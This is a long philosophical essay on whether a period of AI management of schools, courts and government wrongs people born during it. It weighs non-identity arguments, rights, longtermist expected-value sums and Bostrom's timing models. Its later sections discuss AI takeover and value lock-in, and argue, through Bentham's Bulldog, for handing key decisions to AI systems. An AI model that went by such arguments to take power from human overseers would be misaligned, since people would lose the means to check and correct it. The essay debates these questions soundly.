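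On the narrow view, the number of people with a complaint against the founding decision falls as the original population dies. Without longer lifespans, nearly all of them will be dead after 110 years. If the period lasted 1,000 years, they would account for less than 5 per cent of the years people live under AI management. The founders could extend the period from 150 years to 10,000 without making it worse for anyone in the original population, or for anyone whose existence depended on it. Parfit worried that this sort of reasoning would lead people to conclude that they could care less about the remote effects of their policies. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes a 1983 paper in which he says he would be "tempted to suppress the argument" for this reason.

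However, people make other choices after the founding one. The boy exists by the time he is eighteen, so a decision that year about whether to return the schools and courts to human control affects him. If governing would be good for him, and returning control wouldn't put him in danger, then continuing is worse for him than stopping. So even on the narrow view, which weakens only complaints about how the period began, people born during it can object to its *continuation*, and each new generation can do so when it grows up.

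This restores much of the objection's scope, provided that stopping is a real option. If the founders made the arrangement irreversible, or if no humans can run a court any longer, the boy has no later decision to complain about, and he still can't complain about the first one. So on the narrow view, awkwardly, later generations have less to complain about if the founders lock in AI management than if they leave a way to end it.

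### Harm without a comparison

The boy could have a complaint about the founding decision if harming people doesn't require making them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Seana Shiffrin's example of a gold bar that is dropped from the sky as a gift and hits its recipient on the head. The gold may more than make up for her injury, but it has still harmed her.

In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) applies the same thought to people who owe their existence to the act that harms them. Her main case is a lax radioactive waste policy that will cause burns, deformities and early deaths among people who wouldn't exist under a stricter one. Harman says that causing pain, early death or bodily damage harms a person whatever the alternative was, and that each harm is a reason against the policy. The victims' happy years are a reason for it, but a stricter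 policy would give other people similar happy years without the burns. The only remaining reason for the lax policy is that it saves the present generation some inconvenience, which can't justify the harm.

Parfit objects that harm to the child can't explain what Clare does wrong. He contrasts her with Sarah, whose children would all die at forty no matter when she conceived them. Most people think Sarah may have a child, yet she treats her child exactly as Clare treats hers. Harman had answered an earlier version of this objection with a similar pair of women, whose children will be deaf. She says that harm is always a reason against an act, but that other reasons might outweigh it, and that wanting to have any child at all is a much stronger reason than wanting to avoid a two-month wait. This seems right, although it means that whether an act is wrong depends on the alternatives as well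 as on the harm.

The loss of self-government is harder to fit into Harman's account. She needs a standard for distinguishing harm from merely lacking a benefit, and for bodies she suggests the normal healthy state of the species, which the boy meets. A political version might be the normal condition of human beings, but for most of recorded history, most people lived under rulers they hadn't chosen, so he isn't below that standard either. If the standard is a fully self-governing life, nearly everyone alive today falls short, and it would be strange to say that their parents harmed them by having them. Harman's account therefore works well against an AI administration that isolates or traumatises people, but much less well against the good administration in the town.

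Shiffrin's later definition comes closer to the objection. Rabenberg quotes her in *Harm* as saying that a harm is a condition alien enough to a person to cause a substantial clash, or a severe gulf, between it and the person's will. Living under decisions one has no part in might qualify. It clearly would for the deputy headteacher, who wanted to run a school and couldn't. But the boy has no such ambition and usually agrees with what the AI decides, so any clash is doubtful. If having no influence is enough to create a gulf, most voters in large countries are already harmed in this sense.

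### Rights that people have once they exist

James Woodward proposed in 1986 that the complaint should be about rights. In an example he took from Robert Adams, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life and so left him much better off, but the agent still violated his rights.

Gregory Kavka's slave child example shows how this applies to people who would not exist without the wrong. A couple accepts $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. Without the contract they wouldn't have conceived that child, whose life is worth living despite the slavery. Kavka called their conduct outrageous, and a right not to be a slave would explain why. This is the standard example closest to the objection, because the child chiefly lacks freedom rather than health. *Whose Problem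 Is Non-Identity?* points out that theories based on the value of outcomes can often explain why such acts are wrong but have trouble explaining how they wrong the *child*.

The boy would need a right to take part in government. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes one. Arneson denies that any such right is basic, but many people accept it. If they are correct, AI management violates his right once he is an adult, just as it violated the deputy head's, even though the boy wouldn't have existed otherwise.

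Harman thinks Woodward chooses his rights to suit the cases. Woodward denies that people have a right not to lose an arm when amputation is the only way to save their life, but says they do have a right not to be poisoned by waste from a policy they owe their existence to. Harman doesn't see what explains the difference. Woodward also builds exceptions into the right against dangerous policies. In the passage Harman quotes, people have this right *at least* where there is no weighty justification and a safer policy is available. If a right to self-government had the same exceptions, the founders could reply that keeping everyone alive was a very weighty justification.

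Parfit objects that people who are glad to be alive may in effect waive the right. A surgeon who opens an unconscious patient's chest to save her life does nothing wrong, because the patient would plainly have agreed. But the surgeon has no gentler way to help, whereas the AI could return power to the boy without undoing his birth. David Velleman also denies that a child's gladness at being born waives what the child was owed, so the boy can be glad he exists and still object to the AI keeping power.

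An appeal to rights may also imply that too many people act wrongly. Suppose a couple are slaves with no hope of escape, and any child they have will be a slave too. If the child's right makes it wrong for Kavka's couple to have their child, it seems to make it wrong for this couple as well, which is hard to believe. One answer is that Kavka's couple act wrongly because they exploit their child, which the enslaved couple don't do. By this test, parents in the town don't wrong their children by having them. The founders don't clearly exploit anybody either, since they gave up self-government themselves. They would look much worse if they had kept voting and campaigning all their lives and arranged for AI management to begin with their grandchildren.

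Appealing to rights is the best of these ways to extend the complaint to people born during the period, because it doesn't depend on anyone feeling harmed. The appeal is weakest if the world would be extremely dangerous without AI management, which is also when the case for the plan is strongest.

### A community that outlives its members

The third way is to let a community make the complaint. In 1997 the New Zealand government agreed to pay the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu 170 million dollars, largely over land that the Crown had bought from it unfairly in the nineteenth century. None of the sellers were still alive. Their descendants faced the non-identity problem, because different land sales would have led to different marriages and children. But the tribe existed before the sales, and it would still have existed, with more land, if the Crown had dealt fairly.

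A town or nation could complain about AI management in the same way, since it existed before the period and would otherwise have gone on governing itself. This fits Donahue's view that the opportunity for moral achievement belongs to a people as well as to the individuals in it. A town or nation can also outlive its members, so it could still hold the complaint after they die.

A person-affecting view is about persons, and a town is not a person. If what is bad for a town is just what is bad for its residents, the town's complaint is the sum of theirs, which still includes none from the boy. If the objector says instead that something can be bad for the town without being bad for any resident, past or present, she gives up the idea that made premise 4 attractive. She would be weighing the good of an abstract thing that cannot enjoy anything against the happiness of future people.

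It is also unclear whether the community would survive a long period. Ngāi Tahu kept its own leaders and pursued its claim for about 150 years, but a people that made no common decisions for ten generations might share little with its founders beyond a name and a place. The appeal to community is most convincing over a few decades, when many of the original members are still alive and can complain for themselves.

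### People who never governed

At thirty the boy likes the town, trusts the AI and has never wanted to sit on a council. A defender of the plan might say that nobody has a complaint about something they don't regret.

Harman calls this the No Regret Argument and describes a man whom the Nazis imprisoned in a concentration camp. He suffered terribly, but the experience deepened his understanding so much that his life was better overall. The Nazis still wronged him, even though he doesn't wish it hadn't happened. Harman contrasts the camp with an operation that causes pain but saves the patient from worse pain and death. A harm is much easier to justify if it prevents a greater harm of the same kind than if it merely brings benefits. By that standard, thirty years of AI management would be easier to justify as a way to stop a hostile AI from ruling people forever than as a way to make them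 rich.

But her example doesn't settle the boy's case, because the prisoner knows that the camp was dreadful, while the boy sees nothing bad about his situation. The philosopher Jon Elster compared people who stop wanting what they can't have to the fox who decided that the grapes were sour. But the boy hasn't talked himself out of wanting anything. He resembles people today who have never hunted for food with their neighbours, as their distant ancestors did, but he also resembles somebody who grew up without hearing music. None of them feels deprived, so his contentment can't show which comparison is right.

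John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. In the sixtieth year of the period, only people over 78 will have lived as adults under human government, and they may prefer it because they grew up with it. A fairer test would be to let some towns govern themselves throughout the period and let young people move in and out of them. If most of those who tried a self-governing town returned to AI-managed towns within a few years, that would be good evidence that the boy had lost little. It would be better evidence than his own report, because the AI chose what he learned at school about human government.

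The boy's contentment matters more to how much he has lost than to whether he has a right. His *c* may be close to zero while the deputy head's is 40 per cent, but people can have a right they don't care about. In 1908 a group of British women founded a national league to oppose votes for women, and few people now think that its members had no claim to vote because they were content without one. That case was easier, because men had the vote and women didn't, whereas the AI treats all the townspeople alike. Even so, the boy's contentment gives the AI no reason to refuse if he later changes his mind.

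### Extinction and other difficulties for narrow views

Parfit imagines a treatment that would let everyone live for a thousand years but make them unable to have children. Everyone takes it, and human history ends when they die. This is worse for nobody, so on the strong narrow principles it isn't bad and nobody acts wrongly. Parfit thought this conclusion deeply mistaken, given what later generations might achieve. The example is a problem for anyone who uses a narrow view to object to the plan, because that view would apparently also permit people now alive to spend all of humanity's resources on themselves and leave no successors.

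Some people would accept that conclusion because they think nobody has a duty to have children. Extinction can still be bad on this view. A catastrophe that killed eight billion people would be worse for nearly all of them, and that is the kind of extinction the accumulation period is supposed to prevent. Harman regards even a gradual end to humanity as a serious loss to the last people living. The narrow view doesn't count the billions of lives that would never begin as a further loss.

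The person-affecting view is harder to defend when applied to pollution. If a country chooses cheap energy, and the resulting floods kill people centuries later, those people wouldn't have existed under a cleaner policy. David Boonin accepts that the choice isn't wrong. He compares it to keeping money that would have saved a distant child, which most people think is permissible even though giving would be better. Parfit replies that this depends on how much people would have to sacrifice to do better. If the better option requires no sacrifice from anyone, he argues, choosing the worse one is wrong even if it is worse for no one. By that reasoning, the founders would be acting wrongly if they could give the next generation real decisions to make without endangering anyone and didn't, even though nobody born later could say that the choice had made them worse off.

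Narrow principles can also rank outcomes in a bizarre order. In one of Parfit's examples, the first outcome has Mary living to 70 and Kate to 50. In the second, Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25. In the third, Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10. Only Kate exists in both the first and second outcomes, and only Ruth in both the second and third, and each does better in the later one. Under the weak narrow principle, each step therefore looks like an improvement, yet the steps lead from two lives totalling 120 years to two totalling 40. A defender can say that being worse for someone is only one consideration, which others may outweigh. But the obvious consideration to add is how good each life is for whoever lives it, and adding it makes the happiness of possible people count again.

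Person-affecting views remain popular partly because they explain a common belief about having children. As Pummer explains in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, they support the claim that people must not create miserable lives but needn't create happy ones. If people create a miserable child, that child can complain, but if they don't conceive a happy child, there is no child to complain. Parfit admits that this has force but answers that morality is also about giving people reasons to be grateful, and that this requires action.

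Parfit does leave the objector a better position, though. He suggests that people may sometimes owe a smaller benefit to someone who exists rather than a larger one to someone who might, just as parents may save their own child instead of several strangers. Suppose Jack is 70 and about to die. Someone can either give him one more year or ensure that the next person born lives to 80, instead of a different person who would live to 60. Parfit thinks the second choice has the better outcome, because twenty years is more than one, but he finds it fairly plausible that Jack should get his year. Michael Otsuka similarly argues that it matters morally whether a person is worse off than she could have been, while accepting that the overall goodness of a distribution matters too.

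Premise 4 is much easier to defend as a claim about what people owe one another than about which outcome is best. The deputy head can admit that a world with billions of happy descendants is better and still say that nobody may take her working life to bring it about. But there are limits to putting people alive first. Parfit warns that if every generation puts its own smaller benefits first, the quality of life could keep falling until people had wrecked the Earth. Even if a parent may save their own child instead of two strangers, they might not be entitled to do so instead of saving a million.

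## Impersonal reasoning and the size of the future

On an impersonal view, the lives of future people count as much as anyone's. If humanity survives and settles other star systems, far more people may live in the future than have ever lived, and even a million people is a small number by comparison. Someone who reasons this way can agree that people alive now would lose a great deal under AI management and still think the plan is worth it.

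### Why safety is worth a long delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives the future could contain. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Each century of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of about 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion per second. Bostrom's figure for minds running on computers is much higher. A computer powered by a whole star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a brain might take 10¹⁷ operations per second, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. The loss would then be about 10²⁹ lives per second. He says the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge.

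The argument assumes that a happy life counts equally no matter how many other people are happy or when it is lived. Bostrom allows that welfare might include meaningful relationships, noble character and individual expression, not only pleasure. Someone who holds the impersonal view can therefore accept all the objection's claims about the value of self-government, authorship and community.

Bostrom argues that, even given these figures, avoiding catastrophe matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, because a delay would lose only a small part of the future and a catastrophe would lose all of it. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years, raising the chance of settling it by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that time, or ten million years of delay. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years".

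At that rate, a thirty-year accumulation period makes up for its delay if it raises the chance of a long and good future by three millionths of a percentage point. MacAskill's 10,000-year reflection would have to raise it by a thousandth of a percentage point. These figures cover only the lost time, not what could go wrong during the delay. If each year carried a 1 in 10,000 chance that a dictator would permanently seize the AI systems, the chance of this happening within 10,000 years would be about 63 per cent. On the impersonal view, then, a long period is acceptable only if it is extremely safe.

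Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for utilitarians who care mainly about people who exist now or will exist. If nobody alive today will live to enjoy the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He considers that a large disaster, but comparable to world poverty or disease, so preventing it wouldn't automatically come before everything else. However, like Gustafsson and Kosonen, he thinks even a small chance of an extremely long life could give living people an enormous personal stake in the far future, and he considers it overconfident to put that chance below 1 per cent. Living people would need progress to be fast as well as safe, because a cure for ageing can't help them if it arrives after they die. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore be much less willing than an impersonal one to accept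 a slow accumulation period, even a very safe one.

### How the losses of the living compare

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, roughly everything after the next hundred years. They call this claim *strong longtermism* and support it by comparing what money can do for people now and later. Saving a life with malaria bednets costs about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average.

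They then consider spending on AI safety. They assume a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction in the coming century, which they think is highly conservative because surveys of experts usually give 1 to 10 per cent. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of those catastrophes, though they admit there is no hard evidence for such figures. On these assumptions, spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing such a catastrophe.

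The average number of lives that saves depends on the expected number of future people, which comes mostly from the largest possible futures. A 50 per cent chance that nobody lives in the future only halves the expected number. But if people expect ten billion lives a century for a million years, adding a 1 per cent chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years multiplies the expected number by about a hundred. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. They also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, the smallest of which leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

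These estimates can also be roughly compared with what people would lose during the accumulation period. Suppose the period lasts thirty years, the population stays at eight billion, and everyone loses 15 per cent of the value of each year, the top of the range suggested earlier. Together they would lose the equivalent of 36 billion years of life, or 450 million eighty-year lives.

| Expected future lives | Lives saved on average by $100 of AI safety work | Chance of saving the future that would match the loss to people in the period |
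|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 1 in 2.2 quadrillion |

The impersonal view counts all of that loss, including the part that falls on people who, on a narrow person-affecting view, have no grounds to complain that the period began. But 450 million lives are very few compared with even the smallest estimate of the number of future lives.

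Greaves and MacAskill apply their reasoning to spending money and choosing careers, not to anything like the accumulation period. They compare near-term benefits with the best long-term options that do no net harm in the near future, which would exclude the period if it made living people worse off overall. They are also unsure whether their conclusion would hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the most valuable long-term projects. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, suggests that longtermism may apply to fewer decisions than many of its supporters think. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish the minimal version that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive one, and leave open which is more plausible. Reorganising every government on Earth for the sake of the far future seems to require a more expansive version.

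It is also unclear whether the impersonal view favours securing resources for *humanity*. The forum post *The standard case for delaying AI* points out that a consistent impartial utilitarian has no inherent preference for a future dominated by biological humans over one dominated by AI systems. If an unaligned AI filled the galaxy with happy minds of its own kind, the takeover might still be terrible for the people it killed or subdued, but most of the long-run value would remain. The impersonal case for the plan therefore depends on unaligned AI using resources for things of little value, such as paperclips.

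### The case for letting AI systems decide

Bentham's Bulldog, whose real name is Matthew Adelstein, takes impersonal reasoning further than the accumulation plan does. Under the plan, humans decide how to use the resources, but he wants AI systems to make the most important of those decisions, provided they are aligned, well tested, good at philosophy and willing to change their values when they find good reasons to.

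He describes three kinds of future. In the best, decision-makers organise the world around the correct values. In the second, the world follows a compromise among reasonable values. In the worst, no moral view guides the world as a whole, much as now. He guesses that each is worth less than a tenth as much as the one before, so an unguided future would lose more than 99 per cent of what was possible. To show how much a mistake could matter, he uses a dispute about which lives make the world better. Some philosophers think every happy life does, while others think only lives above some threshold of happiness do. If creating vast numbers of barely happy people produced the most happiness, the first group's ideal world could be actively bad according to the second. He doubts that humans will settle such questions well, because few people spend much time on them and fewer still act on the answers.

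Bentham's Bulldog replies to the worry about disenfranchisement by arguing that human control would exclude far more beings than a handoff would. He expects most future conscious beings to be digital. If they could vote, they would eventually make nearly every decision, so humans could prevent a handoff only by denying most of the population a vote. This argument gives little support to the accumulation plan, because under that plan AI systems might govern before anyone has created that population, and might not be conscious themselves. If conscious digital minds did exist during the period, humans could share power with them and still govern, at least until digital minds greatly outnumbered humans.

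Giving digital minds the vote also creates a way to steal elections. A commenter on the essay at Forethought, the research organisation that published it, warned that powerful people could create huge numbers of digital minds to vote in their interests. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AI systems controlled by companies or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The commenter replied that owners could make the systems virtuous to encourage a handoff, then use their access to take control. Making the systems impossible to alter would prevent this, but would also prevent anyone from correcting mistakes in them.

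He also thinks it plausible that the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them, which is close to Arneson's view. Few people object that children can't vote, and nobody thinks the public must be consulted about which cancer drugs to develop. He compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But anyone can see who won a chess game, while people have no comparable way to check whether an AI is right about which lives make the world better. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers about whether AI systems do philosophy better than the best humans. That would be useful evidence, though philosophers disagree about which answers are right. A reader of his follow-up essay, also at Forethought, accepted that people won't be "assured" that an AI has got philosophy right.

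Even if having a say matters in itself, he thinks it would be worth taking away one person's vote to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent.

### Whether humans could keep the solar system

People who value self-government may prefer his compromise, in which humans keep the solar system and AI systems decide what happens everywhere else. The compromise would be hardest to keep during the accumulation period, while rivals were still competing for resources near home. Anyone settling other stars would have to build the first ships from the solar system's materials and power them with energy from the sun. Greaves and MacAskill note that a civilisation throughout the solar system could use over two billion times as much solar power as people do now. A rival that captured part of that power could soon build far more than everyone on Earth could, so AI systems guarding humanity's share of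 distant galaxies would have to defend the solar system first.

Even after the period, humans might not get the "unfettered control" that Bentham's Bulldog offers them. He expects future technology could let small groups threaten huge civilisations. If so, AI systems would have to stop anyone in the solar system from building such weapons, which would mean supervising at least some of what people did there.

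The compromise might work better if humans and AI systems divided decisions by subject instead of by distance. Humans could keep schools, courts and town planning, while AI systems ran defence and heavy industry. How a town teaches history gives a rival little advantage. Even if human control of these areas wasted a tenth of the Earth's output, the loss would be trivial compared with the resources of a single galaxy, so an impersonal planner could easily accept it.

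The planner would be much less willing to accept risk. On the smallest estimate of the future, the total loss to people alive during thirty years of AI management matters less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of losing everything. Suppose the planner calculated that human judges were slightly more likely than an AI to release someone who would engineer a plague. Even if leaving the courts to human judges raised the risk of extinction by only 1 in 100,000, the planner would have reason to take over. People would therefore keep their institutions only while the planner thought those institutions were almost perfectly safe.

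### Impersonal reasons against the plan

Securing resources does little good if people then use them badly. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a small version of the same strategy, in which a society puts money into a fund and waits for a good opportunity to help the far future. A later government might misuse the money, but they argue that a 90 per cent chance of this over a century is only about 2 per cent a year, which investment returns could exceed. As a precedent, they cite Benjamin Franklin, who invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. By 1990, Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. But if one fund is misused, others may do well enough to compensate, whereas humanity might make a single decision about everything it owned at the end of the accumulation period.

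Suppose that, without a period of AI management, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 50 per cent chance of using its resources well. Its chance of a good long future is then 45 per cent. If AI management raised the chance of survival to 99 per cent but left people so out of practice at choosing that their chance of using those resources well fell to 45 per cent, the overall chance would fall slightly, to about 44.6 per cent.

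If Bentham's Bulldog's guesses are even roughly right, the quality of the decision could matter much more than it does in this example. A future guided by the right values would be worth over a hundred times as much as an unguided one, while raising the chance of survival from 90 to 100 per cent would make the future worth only about 11 per cent more. An impersonal planner should therefore care a great deal about how the period affects people's judgement.

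The effect wouldn't necessarily be bad. People who haven't run schools for thirty years will be worse at it, but nobody has any practice at deciding how to use a galaxy. People freed from most work might think about that decision more carefully than voters today. But people who have never argued over a hard collective decision and lived with the result might be easy to sway when they had to make one. No evidence bears directly on this. If they were bad at it, Bentham's Bulldog would presumably leave the decision to AI systems, so the worry could become an argument for never ending the period of AI management.

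AI management could also set people's values before they had a chance to decide anything. An AI instructed to keep humanity's options open still has to decide what children learn, which research to fund and which political movements endanger security. After thirty years, those choices would have produced many of the values that people brought to the big decision.

Greaves and MacAskill explain why a society under AI control might stay in one condition indefinitely. The AI could monitor all of society, copy itself like any other software and never grow old. Greaves and MacAskill are describing a hostile AI, or a dictator who builds his ideology into an AI successor, but a well-meaning AI administration would have the same abilities. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. A safe and comfortable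 world with permanently mediocre values could fit that definition.

Because of this danger, Bentham's Bulldog says people should hand off only to AI systems that don't want to make their present values permanent, and that an early handoff should include a legal way for humans to take power back, similar to a constitutional convention. He adds that human control is also dangerous, since humans have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. In an interview at Forethought, he and Fin Moorhouse discuss how people might select against moral conclusions that seem "weird" and so lock in something mediocre. They consider making the handoff reversible, and also binding humanity to it, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. A reversible handoff would protect people from an AI's mistakes but also let them undo its best decisions.

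It may be impossible to say which of these effects would be largest. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. They reply that expected values already account for ignorance, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to fail dangerously as to make AI safer. This is a good defence of safety research, but it is less convincing for thirty years of AI management, which could plausibly improve or damage human judgement.

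### Tiny chances of enormous value

Many people distrust arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a large and certain one. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives on average, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone else.

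Philosophers call the view that favours such gambles *fanaticism*. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it as the claim that for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better, and for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

Fanaticism is hard to reject. Suppose someone can save a thousand lives for certain. A 99 per cent chance of saving ten thousand seems better, and a 98 per cent chance of saving a hundred thousand seems better still. If each step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten, the chance of saving anyone falls to one in a trillion after about 2,750 steps. Each step seems to be an improvement, so the last gamble should be better than the certainty at the start. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has one of three unpleasant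 implications. On a *reckless* theory, the final gamble is better than the certainty. On a *timid* theory, some step is not worth its tiny increase in risk, however much larger the prize. On the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, adds that avoiding fanaticism can make today's choices depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This could happen, for example, if extra good counts for less when the world already contains a lot of it. Whether a gamble is worth taking today might then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

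A possible middle position is *permissivism*, which leaves some of these options unranked. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, people who dislike fanaticism should prefer this view. Someone who leaves the options unranked could save the thousand or take the gamble without making a mistake. In the accumulation period, a tiny chance of a better cosmic future could then make a sacrifice reasonable but not compulsory.

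Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is among the most plausible reasons their argument might fail, but they doubt that the chances involved are small enough to raise this problem for a whole society. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and wearing a helmet for the ride isn't considered fanatical. They expect $1 billion of AI safety work to change the risk from AI by 1 in 100,000, which is ten times that. They accept that the answer is less clear for an individual whose $10,000 donation might change the risk by one in ten billion.

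Whole societies would decide on an accumulation period, and if they faced a serious threat from unaligned AI, the period might lower the risk of catastrophe by several percentage points. Rejecting fanaticism wouldn't help the objection much. It might justify ignoring the remote chance that people fill the Milky Way, but if humanity stayed on Earth and had 10¹⁴ lives ahead of it, lowering the risk by one percentage point would still save a trillion lives in expectation, more than two thousand times the loss of 450 million.

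Rejecting fanaticism makes a bigger difference once most of the danger has passed. An impersonal planner might want to extend AI management by a century, or take over a town's courts, to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Someone who supported AI management during the emergency could reasonably refuse both.

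## What people now alive stand to gain, and the sums

Someone who rejects impersonal reasoning and counts only people already alive need not reject the accumulation period. Most people now alive will die within a few decades, and aligned AI systems might be able to prevent those deaths. If the plan gave people much longer lives, or removed a serious risk that everyone would die soon, the people who lost self-government could also be the ones who gained most.

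### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how large a risk of death people alive today should accept to get superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than they are. He sets aside the future generations that dominated *Astronomical Waste* and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for advanced heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, because declining the surgery, unlike declining to play roulette, leaves a person in danger. Going without superintelligence is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day.

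His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. Aligned superintelligence would develop medicine that kept everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant risk, people could expect about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. If launching the AI carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

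(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 1,400 years. With the 770 years that Gustafsson and Kosonen derived from the death rate of 30-year-olds, the limit would be about 95 per cent. The result depends much more on whether AI cures ageing. If AI raised people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

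The general version adds the quality of each year. Let *m₀* and *m₁* be the annual risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* the value of a year of life before and after. Launching is then worth the risk when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom expects life to be better after a launch, so he tries values of *q₁* that are equal to *q₀* or higher. But his formula also works if life gets worse. If people lose a share *c* of each year's value because AI systems govern them, and nothing else about their lives changes, *q₁* is (1 − *c*) times *q₀*. The table's columns for equal and doubled quality are Bostrom's. The other two apply his formula to losses of 15 per cent, the top of the range suggested earlier for an average person, and 40 per cent, the figure for someone like the deputy headteacher.

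| Remaining life after launch | Years twice as good | Years equally good | Years 15 per cent worse | Years 40 per cent worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 98.6 per cent | 97.1 per cent | 96.6 per cent | 95.2 per cent |
| 60 years | 66.7 per cent | 33.3 per cent | 21.6 per cent | No risk is acceptable |

Sixty years at 60 per cent of their value are worth 36 ordinary years, so the deputy head would do better to keep the 40 she has. With 1,400 years, which would be worth 840 ordinary ones, the loss hardly matters, even if AI management lasts for her whole life, as these figures assume.

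### How long people should wait

People can also wait for AI to become safer, though some of them will die while they wait. Suppose a launch today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year would cut the risk by two percentage points. About 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the wait would lose about 2 per cent of people who would otherwise have survived. From the start, the loss nearly equals the gain, so the best delay is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, research removes five points in the first year, and the best delay is more than nine years.

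The best delay is shorter when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The table shows how Bostrom's other assumptions change the best delay when research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row after the first keeps the assumptions above it.

| Assumption | Risk starts at 20 per cent | Risk starts at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
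| A year of life counts the same whenever it comes | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount future years by 3 per cent a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting here means caring less about what happens later. It has a larger effect than the table suggests. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 of today's years, and an expected 40 are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the simple choice between launching now and never launching therefore falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. However, if life after a launch would be much better than life now, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner.

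The sums include risk aversion because an extra decade seems to matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. At the level of risk aversion he takes from health economics, a person would accept that gamble only if the chance of dying were below about 40 per cent.

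He thinks the best time to pause is probably after researchers have a system ready to deploy, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They can then test the real system and use it to help with safety work, so the risk may fall quickly at first. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, at 25 per cent for the following year, and much more slowly after that. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends.

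Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might drive research into secret military programmes or require totalitarian enforcement. It might also never end, because the people in charge could always be healthy enough to prefer another few years of caution. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The paper isn't about who should govern after a launch, but its figures can be applied to the accumulation period. If AI systems delayed an anti-ageing treatment by a year, one person in forty would die before getting it, and average life expectancy would fall by about 34 years. If AI management made each year worth half as much to the people living under it, thirty years of it would lose each person the equivalent of 15 years. So a planner who measured everything in life-years should worry more about a six-month delay in medicine than about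 thirty years without self-government. The delay would also mainly harm the old and the sick, who in Bostrom's analysis have more reason to hurry than the young.

### What life-years leave out

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that ordinary people have values this kind of calculation leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes and treated the timing of the operation as a utilitarian planner's decision.

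Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the options. He agreed that parents who care about their children have a reason to wait, but added that people also love their own parents, who may not survive the wait. He thought AI could explain the world better than anyone does now, when most people can't say how their own devices work. People would still have no part in the decisions AI explained. He said the person-affecting view might be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately, but he didn't claim it was correct.

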